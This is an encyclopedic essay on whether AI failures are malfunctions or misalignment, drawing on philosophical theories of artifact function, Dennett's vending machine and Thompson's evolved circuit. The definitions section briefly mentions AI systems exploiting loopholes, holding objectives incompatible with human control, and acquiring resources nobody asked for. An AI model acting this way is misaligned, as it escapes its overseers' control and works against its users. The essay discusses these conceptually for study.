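# Malfunction or misalignment: theories of artifact function applied to AI failures

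## What functions, malfunctions and misalignment are

In the philosophy of technology, an artifact is an object that people make intentionally, for a purpose, and its function is what it is for. An electric kettle is for boiling water. If the heating element burns out and the water stays cold, the kettle malfunctions, meaning that it fails to do something it is supposed to do. The kettle has no goals, so its goals can't explain the failure. People who study AI failures often use another word, misalignment, which in one common sense applies to a system with the wrong goals. Many AI systems have no goals either. An image classifier takes in a picture and outputs a label, but it does not pursue a goal through the label's effects on the world. Such a system is non-agentic, and it is an open question whether its failures have more in common with the kettle's or with those of a human assistant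 who is secretly working for somebody else.

### Functions and malfunctions

"Function" also has a mathematical meaning, which causes confusion in discussions of computers. In mathematics, a function is a mapping that assigns an output to every input, and a classifier is a mapping from pictures to labels. A mapping cannot go wrong, so a classifier that labels a photograph of a cat "dog" has still computed its own mapping correctly. It has failed only by the standard of the purpose people have for it, so malfunction is possible only when "function" means purpose.

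That standard is not a moral one. The philosopher Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, calls function a normative concept because a thing that is supposed to do something can fail to do it. But a kettle that fails to heat water has done nothing morally wrong. Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, separates the two kinds of norm with a hypothetical program called CritIs, built to find and exploit weak points in critical infrastructure, which terrorists use to knock out essential services. CritIs may never malfunction, but what it does is still plainly wrong. A malfunction can also be welcome, as when a murderer's gun jams.

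Not every failure to perform is a malfunction. On Baker's definition, an artifact malfunctions when it fails to perform its intended function even though the function is physically possible and a competent operator is trying to use the artifact under the conditions it was designed for. A car with an empty tank is therefore not malfunctioning, and neither is a computer that fails because a two-year-old is using it. Baker's examples of causes of malfunction include a key cut from metal that is too soft, mortar with too much sand in it, the damage to the space shuttle Columbia at launch, and the Ford Pinto's petrol tanks, which exploded on impact. The Pinto's fault was a design error, since it was in the plan of the car and every correctly made copy had it. Philosophers also distinguish dysfunction, as when a kettle doesn't heat water, from misfunction, as when it boils the water but gives its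 user an electric shock.

A theory of function has to explain why a thing has one function and not another, and its answer has to respect some facts about how functions behave. Artiga gathers the main ones in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*. One is that a side effect is not a function, even if it is regular or happens to be useful. A laptop fan hums as regularly as it cools the computer, but humming is not part of what the fan is for, and this would remain true if the hum happened to send the owner's baby to sleep. Another is that a thing can keep a function it cannot perform. A fan that has seized up is still supposed to cool the computer, which is why its owner can complain about it.

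Some artifacts have functions they have never been able to perform. The nazar, an eye-shaped amulet, is for warding off the evil eye, which does not exist. The philosopher Beth Preston named such cases phantom functions. Baker agrees that amulets have functions but would not call their failure a malfunction, because nothing else could have succeeded either. A theory of function must also account for new inventions. Gideon Sundback's first zipper was for joining two edges of cloth when no other zipper existed, and an early prototype that kept coming apart would have had the same function.

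Theories of function fall into three families. An intention theory holds that an artifact's function is what its designers, makers or users intend it to do. This accounts for the amulet and the first zipper, but it does not easily explain functions that nobody intended, such as a totem pole's role in holding a group together.

In a selected-effects theory, which comes from biology, a thing's function is the past effect that explains why nature or people kept or copied things of that kind. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because natural selection preserved them for doing so. The theory does not require intentions, but the first thing of its kind has no such history, so Sundback's zipper seems to have no function.

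Causal-role theories define a part's function as whatever it currently contributes to a capacity of the whole system. The standard objection is that a burnt-out heating element contributes nothing to boiling, so by this definition it seems to have no function that it could fail to perform.

These theories agree that a working kettle's function is to boil water. People intend it to boil water, manufacturers keep copying kettles because they do so, and the element contributes the heat. The theories compete over cases where intention, history and present contribution would give an artifact different functions, and many philosophers respond by combining them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* describes a spectrum of accounts, from those that rest wholly on human intentions to those that give intentions no special standing, with mixtures in between.

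### Misalignment, narrow and broad

In its narrow sense, misalignment means that a system has goals or motives that conflict with what its makers or users want. Much of this usage goes back to *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), a blog post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He counts an AI as aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. His example is a human assistant who buys apples because they believe the operator likes them, when in fact the operator prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because they were trying to do what the operator wanted. Alignment in this sense concerns motives rather than knowledge or ability, so an honest mistake does not count against it, however much damage the mistake does. Teaching the assistant more about the operator's tastes would make them better at the job without making them more aligned.

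Christiano acknowledges that the definition is hard to apply to systems with very low capabilities. If an assistant cannot even recognise its operator, it may be meaningless to ask whether the two are aligned. It is also unclear what would count as a motive in an AI system. Christiano thinks it is a mistake to equate a system's motive with the objective its makers optimised it for. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be false to say that people aim to maximise it.

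Three years later, on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano added to his definition that a system is misaligned if it is "not trying to do what we want it to do". His example is a system that wants the future to contain a great many paperclips while humanity wants to flourish, which is a case of trying to do something else. Read literally, the definition also makes every kettle misaligned, since kettles don't try to do anything, but Christiano can hardly have meant that. If misalignment requires trying to do something else, then a system that tries to do nothing is neither aligned nor misaligned in the narrow sense.

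In the broad sense, misalignment is any behaviour of an AI system that departs from what its makers or users intend, whatever the system is trying to do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, defines it this way. Its examples range in severity from a chatbot that advises someone to walk to a car wash to avoid the traffic, through hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the deliberate exploiting of loopholes, to lasting objectives that are incompatible with human control. CSIS describes hallucinations as failures of reliability and warns against lumping these problems together, but its definition covers them all. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defines misalignment slightly more broadly, as behaviour out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent.

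The broad definition of misalignment also fits a faulty kettle. A kettle that leaves the water cold does not behave as its makers and users intended. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, it is widely held that malfunction can only mean a mismatch between actual and intended behaviour, which is almost the same as the CSIS definition of misalignment.

Malfunction and misalignment do not always coincide. If someone gives a classifier of skin conditions a photograph of a sofa and it answers "eczema", the answer is useless, but on Baker's conditions the classifier has not malfunctioned, because its designers never meant it for furniture. CritIs works exactly as its makers planned, but it is misaligned under OpenAI's wording because it goes against human values. In many other cases, including most everyday errors of AI systems, "malfunctioning" and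 "misaligned" in the broad sense describe the same events.

The word "malfunction" is used for agents as well as for passive machines. Baum restricts the framework of alignment to agents, meaning systems that perceive their surroundings and act with enough autonomy to achieve goals. Baum then defines the safety of those agents by how well they resist "harmful malfunctions", meaning unintended behaviour that causes harm or plausibly risks it. It is still disputed whether something that is not an agent can be misaligned in any useful sense.

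### How training differs from design

Engineers do not make AI models the way they make kettles. In textbook engineering design, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, engineers translate a client's wishes into functional requirements, the requirements into specifications for the crucial components, and the specifications into a blueprint. They often have to revise an earlier step, but at the end someone can point to the thermostat on the blueprint and explain what it is for.

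The developers of a neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, specify much less. They arrange many simple arithmetical units in layers but don't choose the strength of each connection between them. These strengths are called weights, and a large model has billions. The weights typically start at random values, so the network's output is worthless at first.

Suppose the developers want a classifier that tells cats from dogs. They feed in a photograph of a cat as a list of numbers, the network multiplies and adds its way through the layers, and out comes a probability of, say, 0.30 that the picture shows a cat. A formula called the loss then measures how bad this answer is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, which here comes to about 1.20; a confident right answer would bring the loss close to zero.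 Next, the training program calculates for every weight how the loss would change if that weight were slightly larger, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that makes the loss smaller:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

After this correction, the same photograph might get a probability of 0.31 and a loss of about 1.17. The program repeats this with many photographs, usually in batches, until errors become rare. Nobody decides what any particular weight should be or what it should contribute.

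Chatbots are trained the same way on a far larger scale. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, with the piece that follows as the correct answer. In a further stage, called reinforcement learning, the model produces whole answers and people or other programs give each one a score, known as the reward. The training program then adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. CSIS quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

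An AI system's deployment function is what people design, deploy or use it to do. Training rewards a score, which developers choose because they hope it will rise and fall with the performance they want. The deployment function and the rewarded score can diverge even when no step of the training has gone wrong, a problem that hardly exists for a kettle. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, treats AI systems as artifacts whose ends come from outside, through design, training and deployment, and notes that these ends may not agree with one another or with what users have in mind. If developers reward a system for long-range planning and then use it where resources are scarce, it may start acquiring resources although nobody asked it to. Fourie denies that this is a malfunction, because the system is doing what its imposed ends require in that environment.

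The denial of malfunction needs more support, because a behaviour can follow from a thing's actual structure and still be a malfunction. Everything a broken machine does follows from its structure, and the Pinto's petrol tank obeyed the laws of physics when it exploded. Fourie allows that an artifact can malfunction relative to intention while operating according to its structure, and intention is the standard people normally apply to kettles and cars. A harder problem is that there is no plan for the inner workings of a trained network, whereas the Pinto had one in which an investigator could locate the fault.

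The position paper *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (2026) already uses the word "malfunction" for the failures of robots that run on large learned models. The European Union's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to investigate serious incidents and take corrective action, and retraining a whole model is expensive and may not fix the fault. Investigators therefore need to know which internal components caused a given failure. Existing methods can reveal which concepts a model encodes in general, but not what caused a particular failure. The paper attributes this mainly to researchers asking the wrong causal question, so better questions might help. Even then, an engineer who traced a robot's failure to a cluster of weights would not be in the same position as a repairer who finds a burnt-out element in a kettle. The repairer knows what the element was supposed to do, while the engineer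 has found a cause but may still have no grounds for saying that those weights were supposed to do anything else.

It is therefore unclear how well either term applies to AI systems. If a system isn't trying to do anything, it is doubtful that calling it misaligned adds anything to calling it malfunctioning. But "malfunctioning" may not fit either if nobody specified how the system works, or it may fit only the whole system and none of its parts.

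## A vending machine that accepts a foreign coin: functions from intention and use

In the essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a vending machine built to accept US quarters. Somebody moves it to Panama, where it responds in the same way to quarter-balboas, a local coin. Accepting a quarter-balboa is a mistake in the United States, where the machine's owner wants American money, but it is what the machine is supposed to do in Panama. The machine has no desires of its own and the move changed nothing inside it, so something outside it must determine whether accepting the coin is an error.

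An engineer who took the vending machine apart could learn which metal discs it accepts, but not which ones it ought to accept. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, argues that a thing's proper function, what it is for rather than what it can do, is never one of its intrinsic properties. Someone who studied the boiler, piston and beam of an early steam engine could work out that it can drive a water pump, but not that it is for driving pumps, since people could also use it to tear things apart.

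### Whose intentions count

On the simplest intention theory, an artifact's function is whatever its designer intended. This explains why accepting the foreign coin is an error in the United States, but it gives the wrong answer in Panama. The designers intended the machine to accept only quarters, so it would make a mistake every time it served a Panamanian customer. If any user's intention were enough, the theory would give the right answer in Panama, but a customer who wanted a free drink could give the machine the function of accepting steel washers. Houkes and Vermaas (2010), in *Technical Functions*, treat this as a central difficulty for intention theories, which have to specify which people count and which of their wishes and beliefs matter.

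One common answer separates design functions, which come from designers, from use functions, which come from how people use a thing, such as opening a paint tin with a screwdriver. On this view, only a failure to perform the design function counts as a malfunction. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) gives the example of a telephone used as a doorstop. If the door swings shut anyway, the telephone is not a faulty doorstop, because it was never a doorstop.

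The line between design and use is harder to draw for things that nobody manufactured. Toyoshima and Jansen (2025), in *Malfunctioning Artifacts*, compare a pebble that someone intends to use against evil spirits with one intended as a paperweight. On a prevailing view, the first is an artifact, because it is an amulet, while the second is a natural object that happens to be useful. But it is hard to say how the two intentions differ.

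Intentions are also too easy to form. De Ridder imagines a mad designer who sets out to build a spacecraft from matchsticks. The designer's intention does not make the result a spacecraft, because matchsticks could never form one. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, calls the usual view that function depends on the maker's intentions "fatally flawed". The matchsticks and the move to Panama count heavily against a theory based on the maker's intentions alone, but they are compatible with one that also includes what the thing can do and what later users plan to do with it.

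### The ICE theory

Houkes and Vermaas built such a theory from parts of all three families. They call it ICE, for intentional, causal-role and evolutionist (their word for theories based on a history of selection). In a later paper, *Theories of Technical Functions*, they argue that the three families' strengths and weaknesses complement one another, but that simply joining the theories keeps the old problems or creates new ones.

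Their central idea is the use plan, a series of considered actions, at least one of which involves handling the artifact, that someone takes to reach a goal. The American owner's plan is to fill the machine with drinks, plug it in where people will pass, and empty the coin box every week. The customer's part is to insert a quarter, press a button and take a can. On this theory, designing is primarily developing use plans, and an artifact has its functions relative to a plan.

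van Eck and Weber (2014), in *Function Ascription and Explanation*, set out a general version of the theory that Houkes and Vermaas presented in 2011. A person is justified in ascribing a capacity to an artifact as its function, relative to a use plan and a body of evidence, if three conditions hold:

- **I (intention):** the person believes that the artifact has the capacity, and that the plan reaches its goals partly because of it.
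- **C (causal role):** the person can justify both beliefs from the evidence.
- **E (evolution):** the person has passed on the plan and these beliefs to others, or has received the plan along with testimony that its designer holds these beliefs.

Each condition excludes some cases. A physician who prescribes a placebo does not believe that the pill has the capacity to cure, so condition I fails. Someone who hangs up an old horseshoe for luck may sincerely believe in it but usually cannot justify the belief, so condition C fails. A light switch can set off an explosion in a room full of leaking gas, and anyone who knows some chemistry can explain how, but no designer has handed down a plan for using switches that way, so condition E fails.

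For a first-time user, the evidence can be just the label or what other people say, as De Ridder notes, while an engineer would normally have test results and a scientific explanation. Houkes and Vermaas allow the history that condition E requires to cover only the design process, so the first nuclear power plant had a function straight away.

In the United States, releasing a drink in exchange for a US quarter meets all three conditions for being a function of the vending machine. The owner believes that the machine can do this and that the business depends on it. The manual and a few trial purchases justify the belief, and the manufacturer supplied the plan. The machine can also release a drink in exchange for a quarter-balboa, but that ability does not contribute to the success of the American plan. If anything, it costs the owner money. Condition I therefore fails, so accepting quarter-balboas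 is not one of the machine's functions there.

In Panama, a new owner tries the machine with a quarter-balboa, finds that it works, and puts up a sign telling customers which coin to use. The machine's ability to accept the coin, which was useless in the United States, now meets all three conditions. The new owner also counts as a designer, because Houkes and Vermaas use the word broadly. Their designers of the telephone include Alexander Graham Bell, who developed it to help people who were hard of hearing, the engineers who adapted it for general communication, and parents who use one to listen in on their sleeping children. An AI system's deployment function can change in the same way when people put the system to a new use.

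Moving the machine to Panama matters only because it brings a new plan for its use. If the new owner ran a hostel there for American tourists and wanted only US quarters, accepting a quarter-balboa would still be an error. While the machine sits in a crate on the dock, the American plan is the only one. On a selected-effects theory, its function would change even later, once people kept or copied such machines because they accepted the local coin.

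Malfunction causes some trouble for condition I. De Ridder imagines that a practical joker has secretly removed the microphone from a telephone. Its owner still believes, with good reason, that the phone can transmit a voice, so the owner can justifiably say what it is for. But once the owner discovers the joke, they no longer believe this, and the phone seems to lose its function just when the owner wants to complain that it doesn't work. De Ridder's remedy is to require only that the owner believe the phone has *or should have* the capacity, or, if it has worn out, that it used to have it.

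A use plan can also fail while the artifact keeps its capacity. A car with an empty tank still has the capacity to drive, but its driver has left out a step of the plan. In *Malfunctioning*, a chapter of the same book, Houkes and Vermaas (2010) acknowledge that much of their explanation of malfunction comes from the theory of use and design, not the theory of functions.

Because the ICE theory concerns what people are justified in saying, it may leave open what a thing is for. Suppose a reputable dealer wrongly assures a Panamanian buyer that a different machine takes quarter-balboas. The buyer is justified in ascribing that function to the machine, but a technician who has tested it and knows that its makers never promised this is not. The theory explains why each is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the machine is malfunctioning when it rejects the coin.

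De Ridder wants a firmer standard and holds that a competent designer's intentions fix an artifact's proper function objectively. Society supports this with laws and sanctions that hold designers to their promises. A driver can therefore insist that a new car ought to start, even on the first morning. The driver has a much weaker complaint if the sound of driving has always sent their child to sleep and one day fails to, because that expectation rests on past experience and not on anything a designer promised.

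### When a failure is a malfunction

A vending machine that accepts a quarter-balboa in the United States has made an error, but it may not be malfunctioning. It is a borderline case under both clauses of Baker's definition from the previous section.

Clause (a) covers only functions that are physically possible to perform, which excludes those of perpetual motion machines and amulets. A device that explodes because its designer overlooked a build-up of gas pressure has malfunctioned, since its mechanism did not operate as expected. A perpetual motion machine, by contrast, may operate exactly as planned and still stop. How clause (a) applies to the vending machine depends on how fully one describes the machine's function. A machine that also releases a drink for a quarter-balboa has not failed if its function is to release a drink for a US quarter. It has failed if its function is to release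 a drink only for a US quarter, provided that some possible detector could tell the coins apart.

Clause (b) requires a competent operator to attempt the intended use in the intended conditions. A customer who knowingly pays with a foreign coin is not doing this. The owner who left the machine running is attempting the intended use, but the conditions may not be the intended ones, since the designers may have planned only for coins that circulate in the United States. If the designers meant the machine to reject foreign coins, accepting one is both a malfunction and a design error. If they never considered foreign coins, the machine is working properly when it accepts one, even though the owner loses a drink.

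Because of clause (b), an artifact malfunctions in Baker's sense only when someone tries to use it. Toyoshima and Jansen, drawing on Jansen's earlier work, distinguish having a malfunction from malfunctioning. A car with a fuel-soaked ignition plug has a malfunction all night in the garage, but it is malfunctioning only when somebody tries to start it. Baker's definition covers the failed start but not the hidden fault, which a mechanic would want to find before anyone needed the car.

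Floridi and colleagues would judge an artifact by its capacity. A sound anti-aircraft missile sometimes misses, and in their view it is faulty only if it *cannot* hit the kind of target it was designed for. Under Baker's wording, a miss in the right conditions seems to be a malfunction however good the missile is. The capacity test is closer to how people treat vending machines, since an owner would not call a technician over one rejected quarter in a thousand.

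Philosophers have also identified four marks of technical malfunction. Calling a thing malfunctioning implies a negative evaluation and a reason not to use it. The cause lies in the thing itself rather than its circumstances. The thing remains a member of its kind, so a malfunctioning kettle is still a kettle. People sometimes repair malfunctioning things.

A vending machine whose worn detector has started to accept steel washers has all four marks. The machine that takes quarter-balboas in the United States has at least three. Its owner has a reason not to install it near a port where Panamanian sailors come ashore, it is still a vending machine, and a technician could fit a more discriminating detector. The fourth mark, that the cause lies in the machine, is doubtful because the detector works exactly as it did when it left the factory. If the Panamanian owner sold the machine back to somebody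 in Texas, accepting the quarter-balboa would change from correct to mistaken without any change in the detector, so by this mark a response can be an error without a fault inside the machine.

The philosopher Maarten Franssen uses the first mark to define malfunction. On his definition, a malfunctioning kettle has features that give anyone who wants to boil water a reason not to use it. Floridi and colleagues object that a car's pollution is also a reason not to drive it, yet people don't usually say that every petrol car malfunctions. Requiring a decisive reason would exclude too much, since a car with a horrible squeal is malfunctioning even if its owner sensibly keeps driving it.

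Philosophers also disagree about whether a malfunctioning artifact still belongs to its kind. In *Two Conceptions of Technical Malfunction*, Jespersen and Carrara (2011) distinguish two readings of "malfunctioning". On the subsective reading, it works like "rusty", so a malfunctioning vending machine is still a vending machine, just as a rusty one is. On the privative reading, it works like "counterfeit", so a malfunctioning vending machine is not a vending machine, just as a counterfeit quarter is not a quarter. On both readings, the thing lacks the disposition to function as a vending machine.

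Toyoshima and Jansen think the choice depends at least partly on how people define the kind. A smartphone that can no longer make calls is still a smartphone if the word means a pocket computer, but perhaps not if a smartphone has to be a telephone. Ordinary complaints favour the subsective reading, since an owner who calls a technician wants the vending machine repaired and doesn't think it has turned into something else. The privative reading fits extreme damage better. As De Ridder remarks, it would be hard to keep calling something a television set after a jackhammer has broken it into a thousand pieces.

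### Prototypes that never work

The philosopher Beth Preston has raised two objections to theories of function, from opposite sides. One concerns prototypes that never work. Suppose an inventor builds the first coin-operated drinks machine and it never recognises a coin. If the inventor's intention is enough to give the machine a function, then its function is to sell drinks from the day it is finished, although no machine has ever sold one. On that view, it is hard to deny that the matchstick spacecraft has a function too.

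On Baker's definition, the failed prototype has its intended function, and its failure can count as a malfunction because a coin-operated machine is physically possible. On the ICE theory, whether the inventor can justifiably ascribe that function depends on their evidence that the machine will work. Sound drawings and successful tests of the separate parts can provide that justification, but the designer of the matchstick spacecraft has none. De Ridder's amendment lets the inventor keep ascribing the function after the machine has failed, on the grounds that it *should* have worked.

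But the mad designer would also say that the matchsticks should have flown. De Ridder excludes this case by requiring designers to be competent, meaning broadly rational, skilful and with good reasons for their beliefs. The requirement gives sensible results at both extremes, but it is less helpful for the many prototypes in between, where a capable inventor had respectable reasons that turned out to be wrong. Oddly, it also implies that two identical failed devices could differ in function if one inventor had done the calculations and the other had guessed.

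Preston's other objection concerns phantom functions, which the previous section illustrated with the nazar. *Phantom Functions and the Evolutionary Theory of Artefact Proper Function* (2019) discusses feng shui mirrors, which are for deflecting qi energy although no mirror can deflect it. Preston used such cases against selected-effects theories of artifacts, because an effect that never occurred cannot explain why people have reproduced the mirrors for generations.

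Intention theories easily account for the mirrors' function, since people plainly intend them to deflect qi. The ICE theory has trouble because it includes what Houkes and Vermaas call the support desideratum, which requires some measure of support for ascribing a function to an artifact. A believer who cannot justify the belief that the mirror works is therefore not justified in ascribing the function. An outside observer can still report that the people who make and hang the mirrors ascribe that function to them. This seems a reasonable compromise, since it preserves the anthropologist's description of what the mirrors are for and gives up only the claim that the believers are right.

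Preston later proposed a criterion under which phantom functions can be proper functions. Holm (2017), in *The Problem of Phantom Functions*, replies that this criterion cannot explain why a thing with a proper function is *supposed* to do anything, and that it conflicts with Preston's own account of how copies of a new prototype acquire their functions. No theory in this dispute is fully satisfactory. A theory on which mirrors have the function of deflecting qi has to loosen the link between function and performance, and that link is what kept the matchsticks from counting as a spacecraft.

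### Functions as a guide to intervention

These theories are mostly about what makes it correct to say that a thing has a function. A 2023 persistence theory of artifact functions starts instead from how people use such statements. Knowing what a technology is for helps people work out how to use it and how to intervene when it has bad effects or lacks good ones. On this theory, an artifact's function consists of the effects that help its kind persist under present conditions. Mobile phones currently persist partly because they make money for the companies that sell them, so making money is part of their function, whatever their users have in mind.

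Suppose one model of vending machine often keeps customers' change. If this is a malfunction, the obvious response is to call a technician. But if the model stays on the market largely because owners profit from the change it keeps, then on the persistence theory, keeping change is one of its functions. Repairing one coin return would then help little, because owners would have a reason to leave the next one unrepaired or to buy another model that does the same. Customers would do better to demand a law requiring refunds, which would remove the profit that keeps the model in use.

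The philosopher Justin Garson has similarly argued that calling a mental disorder a dysfunction can be misleading if the disorder has a function of its own, because the label suggests that treatment should restore an earlier working state.

Social scientists would have to determine whether a product really persists because of a particular effect, which may be hard to do. The theory also departs from ordinary speech, since few customers would agree that a machine that swallows their change is doing what it is supposed to do. But it need not replace the intention theories. According to its 2023 defence, different accounts of function may serve different purposes. A customer can cite the manufacturer's promises to get a refund from the owner, and use the persistence theory to explain why the machine keeps swallowing change.

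## A circuit produced by artificial evolution: functions from selection history

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996) describes an electronic circuit that nobody designed. Adrian Thompson chose its task, telling a low tone from a high one, and left the wiring to a computer program that imitates natural selection. The finished circuit did the job almost perfectly, but some of the parts it depended on had no visible connection to the output. An intention theory can explain what the whole circuit is for, because Thompson wanted something that distinguished the tones. It cannot easily explain what those parts are for, because nobody had any plans for them. Selected-effects theories base the parts' functions on the selection history that produced them.

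### Breeding a circuit

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of identical logic cells that a computer can reconfigure by rewriting the chip's memory. He worked with a ten-by-ten corner of the grid. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, determined what each cell computed and how it passed signals to its four neighbours.

The input was a square wave of either 1 or 10 kilohertz, and the output was supposed to settle at 5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the waves would have made this easy, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A single cell responds within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the waves it had to help measure, and many people thought the task was impossible.

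The program started with 50 random strings. It configured the chip with each string in turn, fed in five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output voltage over each burst. It then calculated a score:

score = 1/10 × | k₁ × (sum of readings for 1 kHz) − k₂ × (sum of readings for 10 kHz) |

The constants k₁ and k₂ are nearly equal. Thompson adjusted them so that a circuit passing its input straight to the output would score zero. A circuit scored well if its average voltage differed greatly between the two tones. The vertical bars mean that the sign of the difference doesn't matter, so a circuit could use 5 volts for either tone.

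The program made the next generation by copying the best string unchanged and breeding the other 49 from parents it selected by rank. The best string was expected to leave twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one. The program often combined parts of two parents, and it flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.

The best of the original 50 circuits put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input, and scored slightly above zero only because of measurement noise. After 220 generations, the best circuit was more or less copying its input. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks. Earlier attempts had failed because the scoring registered only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, so small improvements did not raise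 the score.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. About half of the circuit had no path to the output. He had a program fix cells at constant values one by one, keeping each fix if the circuit worked as well as before. This left 32 cells that contributed to the circuit's performance, including some with no path to the output. One cell's computed result was not sent to any other cell, yet fixing that result severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Later tests indicated that they adjust delicate time delays in nearby connections, although the circuit's basic timing mechanism remained partly unexplained.

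### What the unconnected cell is for

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a formula for functions that does not require a designer. The function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. For example, hearts are there because they pump blood, and pumping blood is a consequence of their being there.

The unconnected cell at the bottom right seems to fit this formula. Its influence on its neighbours results from its setting, and the setting is there because strings with that setting scored better and left more copies. The cell also slightly raises the laboratory's electricity bill, but that did not affect the score, so it is only a side effect.

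Wright's formula is too broad, however. In a counterexample by the philosopher Christopher Boorse, a hose leaks gas, and the gas knocks out the scientist who would otherwise have repaired it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, but releasing gas is not its function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, who developed the selected-effects theory in the 1980s and 1990s, required that an item with a function be a copy of earlier items that did better than their rivals. The leak keeps itself going, but it is not a copy of earlier leaks.

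Millikan calls the basic kind of function a direct proper function. A thing has one if it belongs to a line of copies and what earlier members did helps explain why copies still exist. The 18 bits that configure the unconnected cell in the final circuit are copies of bits in earlier strings. If their effect on the neighbouring cells helped those strings to be selected, then producing that effect is the cell's direct proper function.

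Holding the cell at a constant value shows that it contributes now, but not that selection favoured it for that contribution. Thompson reports that the 50 strings had already become genetically similar before the scores began to rise, so some settings probably spread by chance. Each generation had 49 new strings, with 2.7 mutations for every 1,800 bits, so across the population about one mutation per generation would land on the 18 bits of any given cell. But once the circuit depended on the cell, strings in which such a mutation spoiled it would have scored lower and left fewer offspring. Many selected-effects theorists count recent selection of this kind as enough for a function, whatever first made the setting common.

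An exact duplicate of a thing with a function can, like the first zipper, lack the history that the theory requires. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which applies selection-based functions to AI systems, discusses Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule double of a person created by a fluke. Swampman's heart pumps blood, but no ancestor's heart explains why it is there. Similarly, if one of Thompson's 50 random strings had happened to match the final one, its unconnected cell would have influenced its neighbours in the same way, but the cell would at first have had no direct proper function.

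Some new things have Millikan's other kind of function, a derived proper function, which comes from the device that produces them. For example, a chameleon's skin has a mechanism for matching the animal's colour to its surroundings. If the chameleon sits on a pattern that no chameleon has ever sat on, its new colouring still has the derived function of matching that pattern.

Engineers keep and reuse evolutionary programs because they produce solutions to the problems they are given. The circuit that Thompson's program produced therefore has the derived function of telling his two tones apart, and the unconnected cell plausibly has the derived function of helping the circuit do so. The case for assigning a derived function to a random mutation that the program has not yet tested is much weaker, since most mutations do not help.

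On Neander's account, a part malfunctions if it is unable to do what selection favoured such parts for doing. If a flaw developed in the silicon and stopped the unconnected cell from influencing its neighbours, the cell would be malfunctioning, even though nobody ever intended it to influence them and Thompson did not know how it did so.

Unsuitable surroundings can also cause a failure. Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, and the output began to flicker on one of the tones. During the experiment the chip had stayed within about five degrees of 31°C. The heated cells may have kept every ability that selection had favoured, so the case is more like a car with an empty tank than a car with a broken engine.

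### Can a thing malfunction if it never worked?

Selected-effects theorists often present their explanation of malfunction as a decisive advantage. The standard difficulty for causal-role theories is a case like a burnt-out heating element, which can no longer heat. On the selected-effects view, the element still has the function of heating because its history hasn't changed. In *Malfunctions* (2000), the philosopher Paul Davies calls the claim that selected-effects theories can explain malfunction a "persistent boast" and argues that it is false.

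His argument depends on which things belong to the class that has the function. Dark wings helped peppered moths survive on sooty trees by making them harder for birds to see. Selection favoured dark wings, not wings of every colour, and a pale wing is not a malfunctioning dark wing. If past success defines a class, the class contains only things with the property that brought the success. Something without that property is outside the class, so it lacks the function and cannot fail at it.

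Thompson's circuit is a similar case. He loaded his final population of strings into a different part of the same chip, and the performance of the previously best circuit fell by about 7 per cent. Nominally identical cells differ slightly in their electrical properties. Suppose the unconnected cell has no useful influence on its neighbours in the new location. If the class consists of cells that exert this influence, the relocated cell is not a member and so cannot be malfunctioning. If the class consists of every cell that has ever occupied that position in a circuit, it also includes first-generation cells, whose random settings had never helped anything, and it is absurd to say that all those cells were malfunctioning.

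Davies concludes that historical theories explain malfunction no better than rival theories, and that philosophers who want to describe nature scientifically should give up the idea that natural things malfunction.

One reply is that Davies's argument doesn't apply to damage that comes later. A cell that exerted the right influence on the day it was made was a member of the class by Davies's own standard, and the theory doesn't require it to keep that ability to remain a member. The burnt-out heating element can therefore still count as malfunctioning, but the reply doesn't help with things that were defective from the start, such as a congenitally malformed heart or the relocated cell.

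For these cases, defenders of the theory distinguish belonging to a class from being able to perform its function. A thing belongs to the class if it descends from members that selection favoured and its structure is close enough to theirs. In Holt-Oram syndrome, for example, a mutation in a single gene often leaves a hole in the wall between the two sides of the heart. The organ is still a heart, though one that works badly, because it descends from hearts that pumped blood well and closely resembles them. A shapeless lump of tissue in the same place would not be a heart, because its structure would be too different.

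The reply works well for the circuit, because the cell's setting and its influence are easy to tell apart. The relocated cell has inherited the 18 bits but lacks the influence those bits used to produce, so it is malfunctioning. The first-generation cells with other settings do not belong to the class. A cell with three of its bits flipped is harder to classify, but Millikan accepts borderline cases between a malformed eye and a misplaced lump of tissue.

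Davies's comparison with rival theories holds only in part, because a causal-role theorist can also classify by structure and say that the relocated cell is of a kind that usually helps, although this one doesn't. A theory based on selection history still has an advantage if failure becomes common. If a manufacturing fault spoiled nine out of ten copies of the circuit, such cells would no longer usually help, but selection would still have favoured them for helping.

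### Does gradient descent select anything?

Thompson's experiment had a population of competing circuits, strings that left copies, and random mutations. Neural network training normally has none of these. It uses gradient descent to adjust a single network, which leaves no offspring, and the changes to the weights follow the slope of the loss instead of being random. If selection requires all three, gradient descent cannot give a network direct proper functions.

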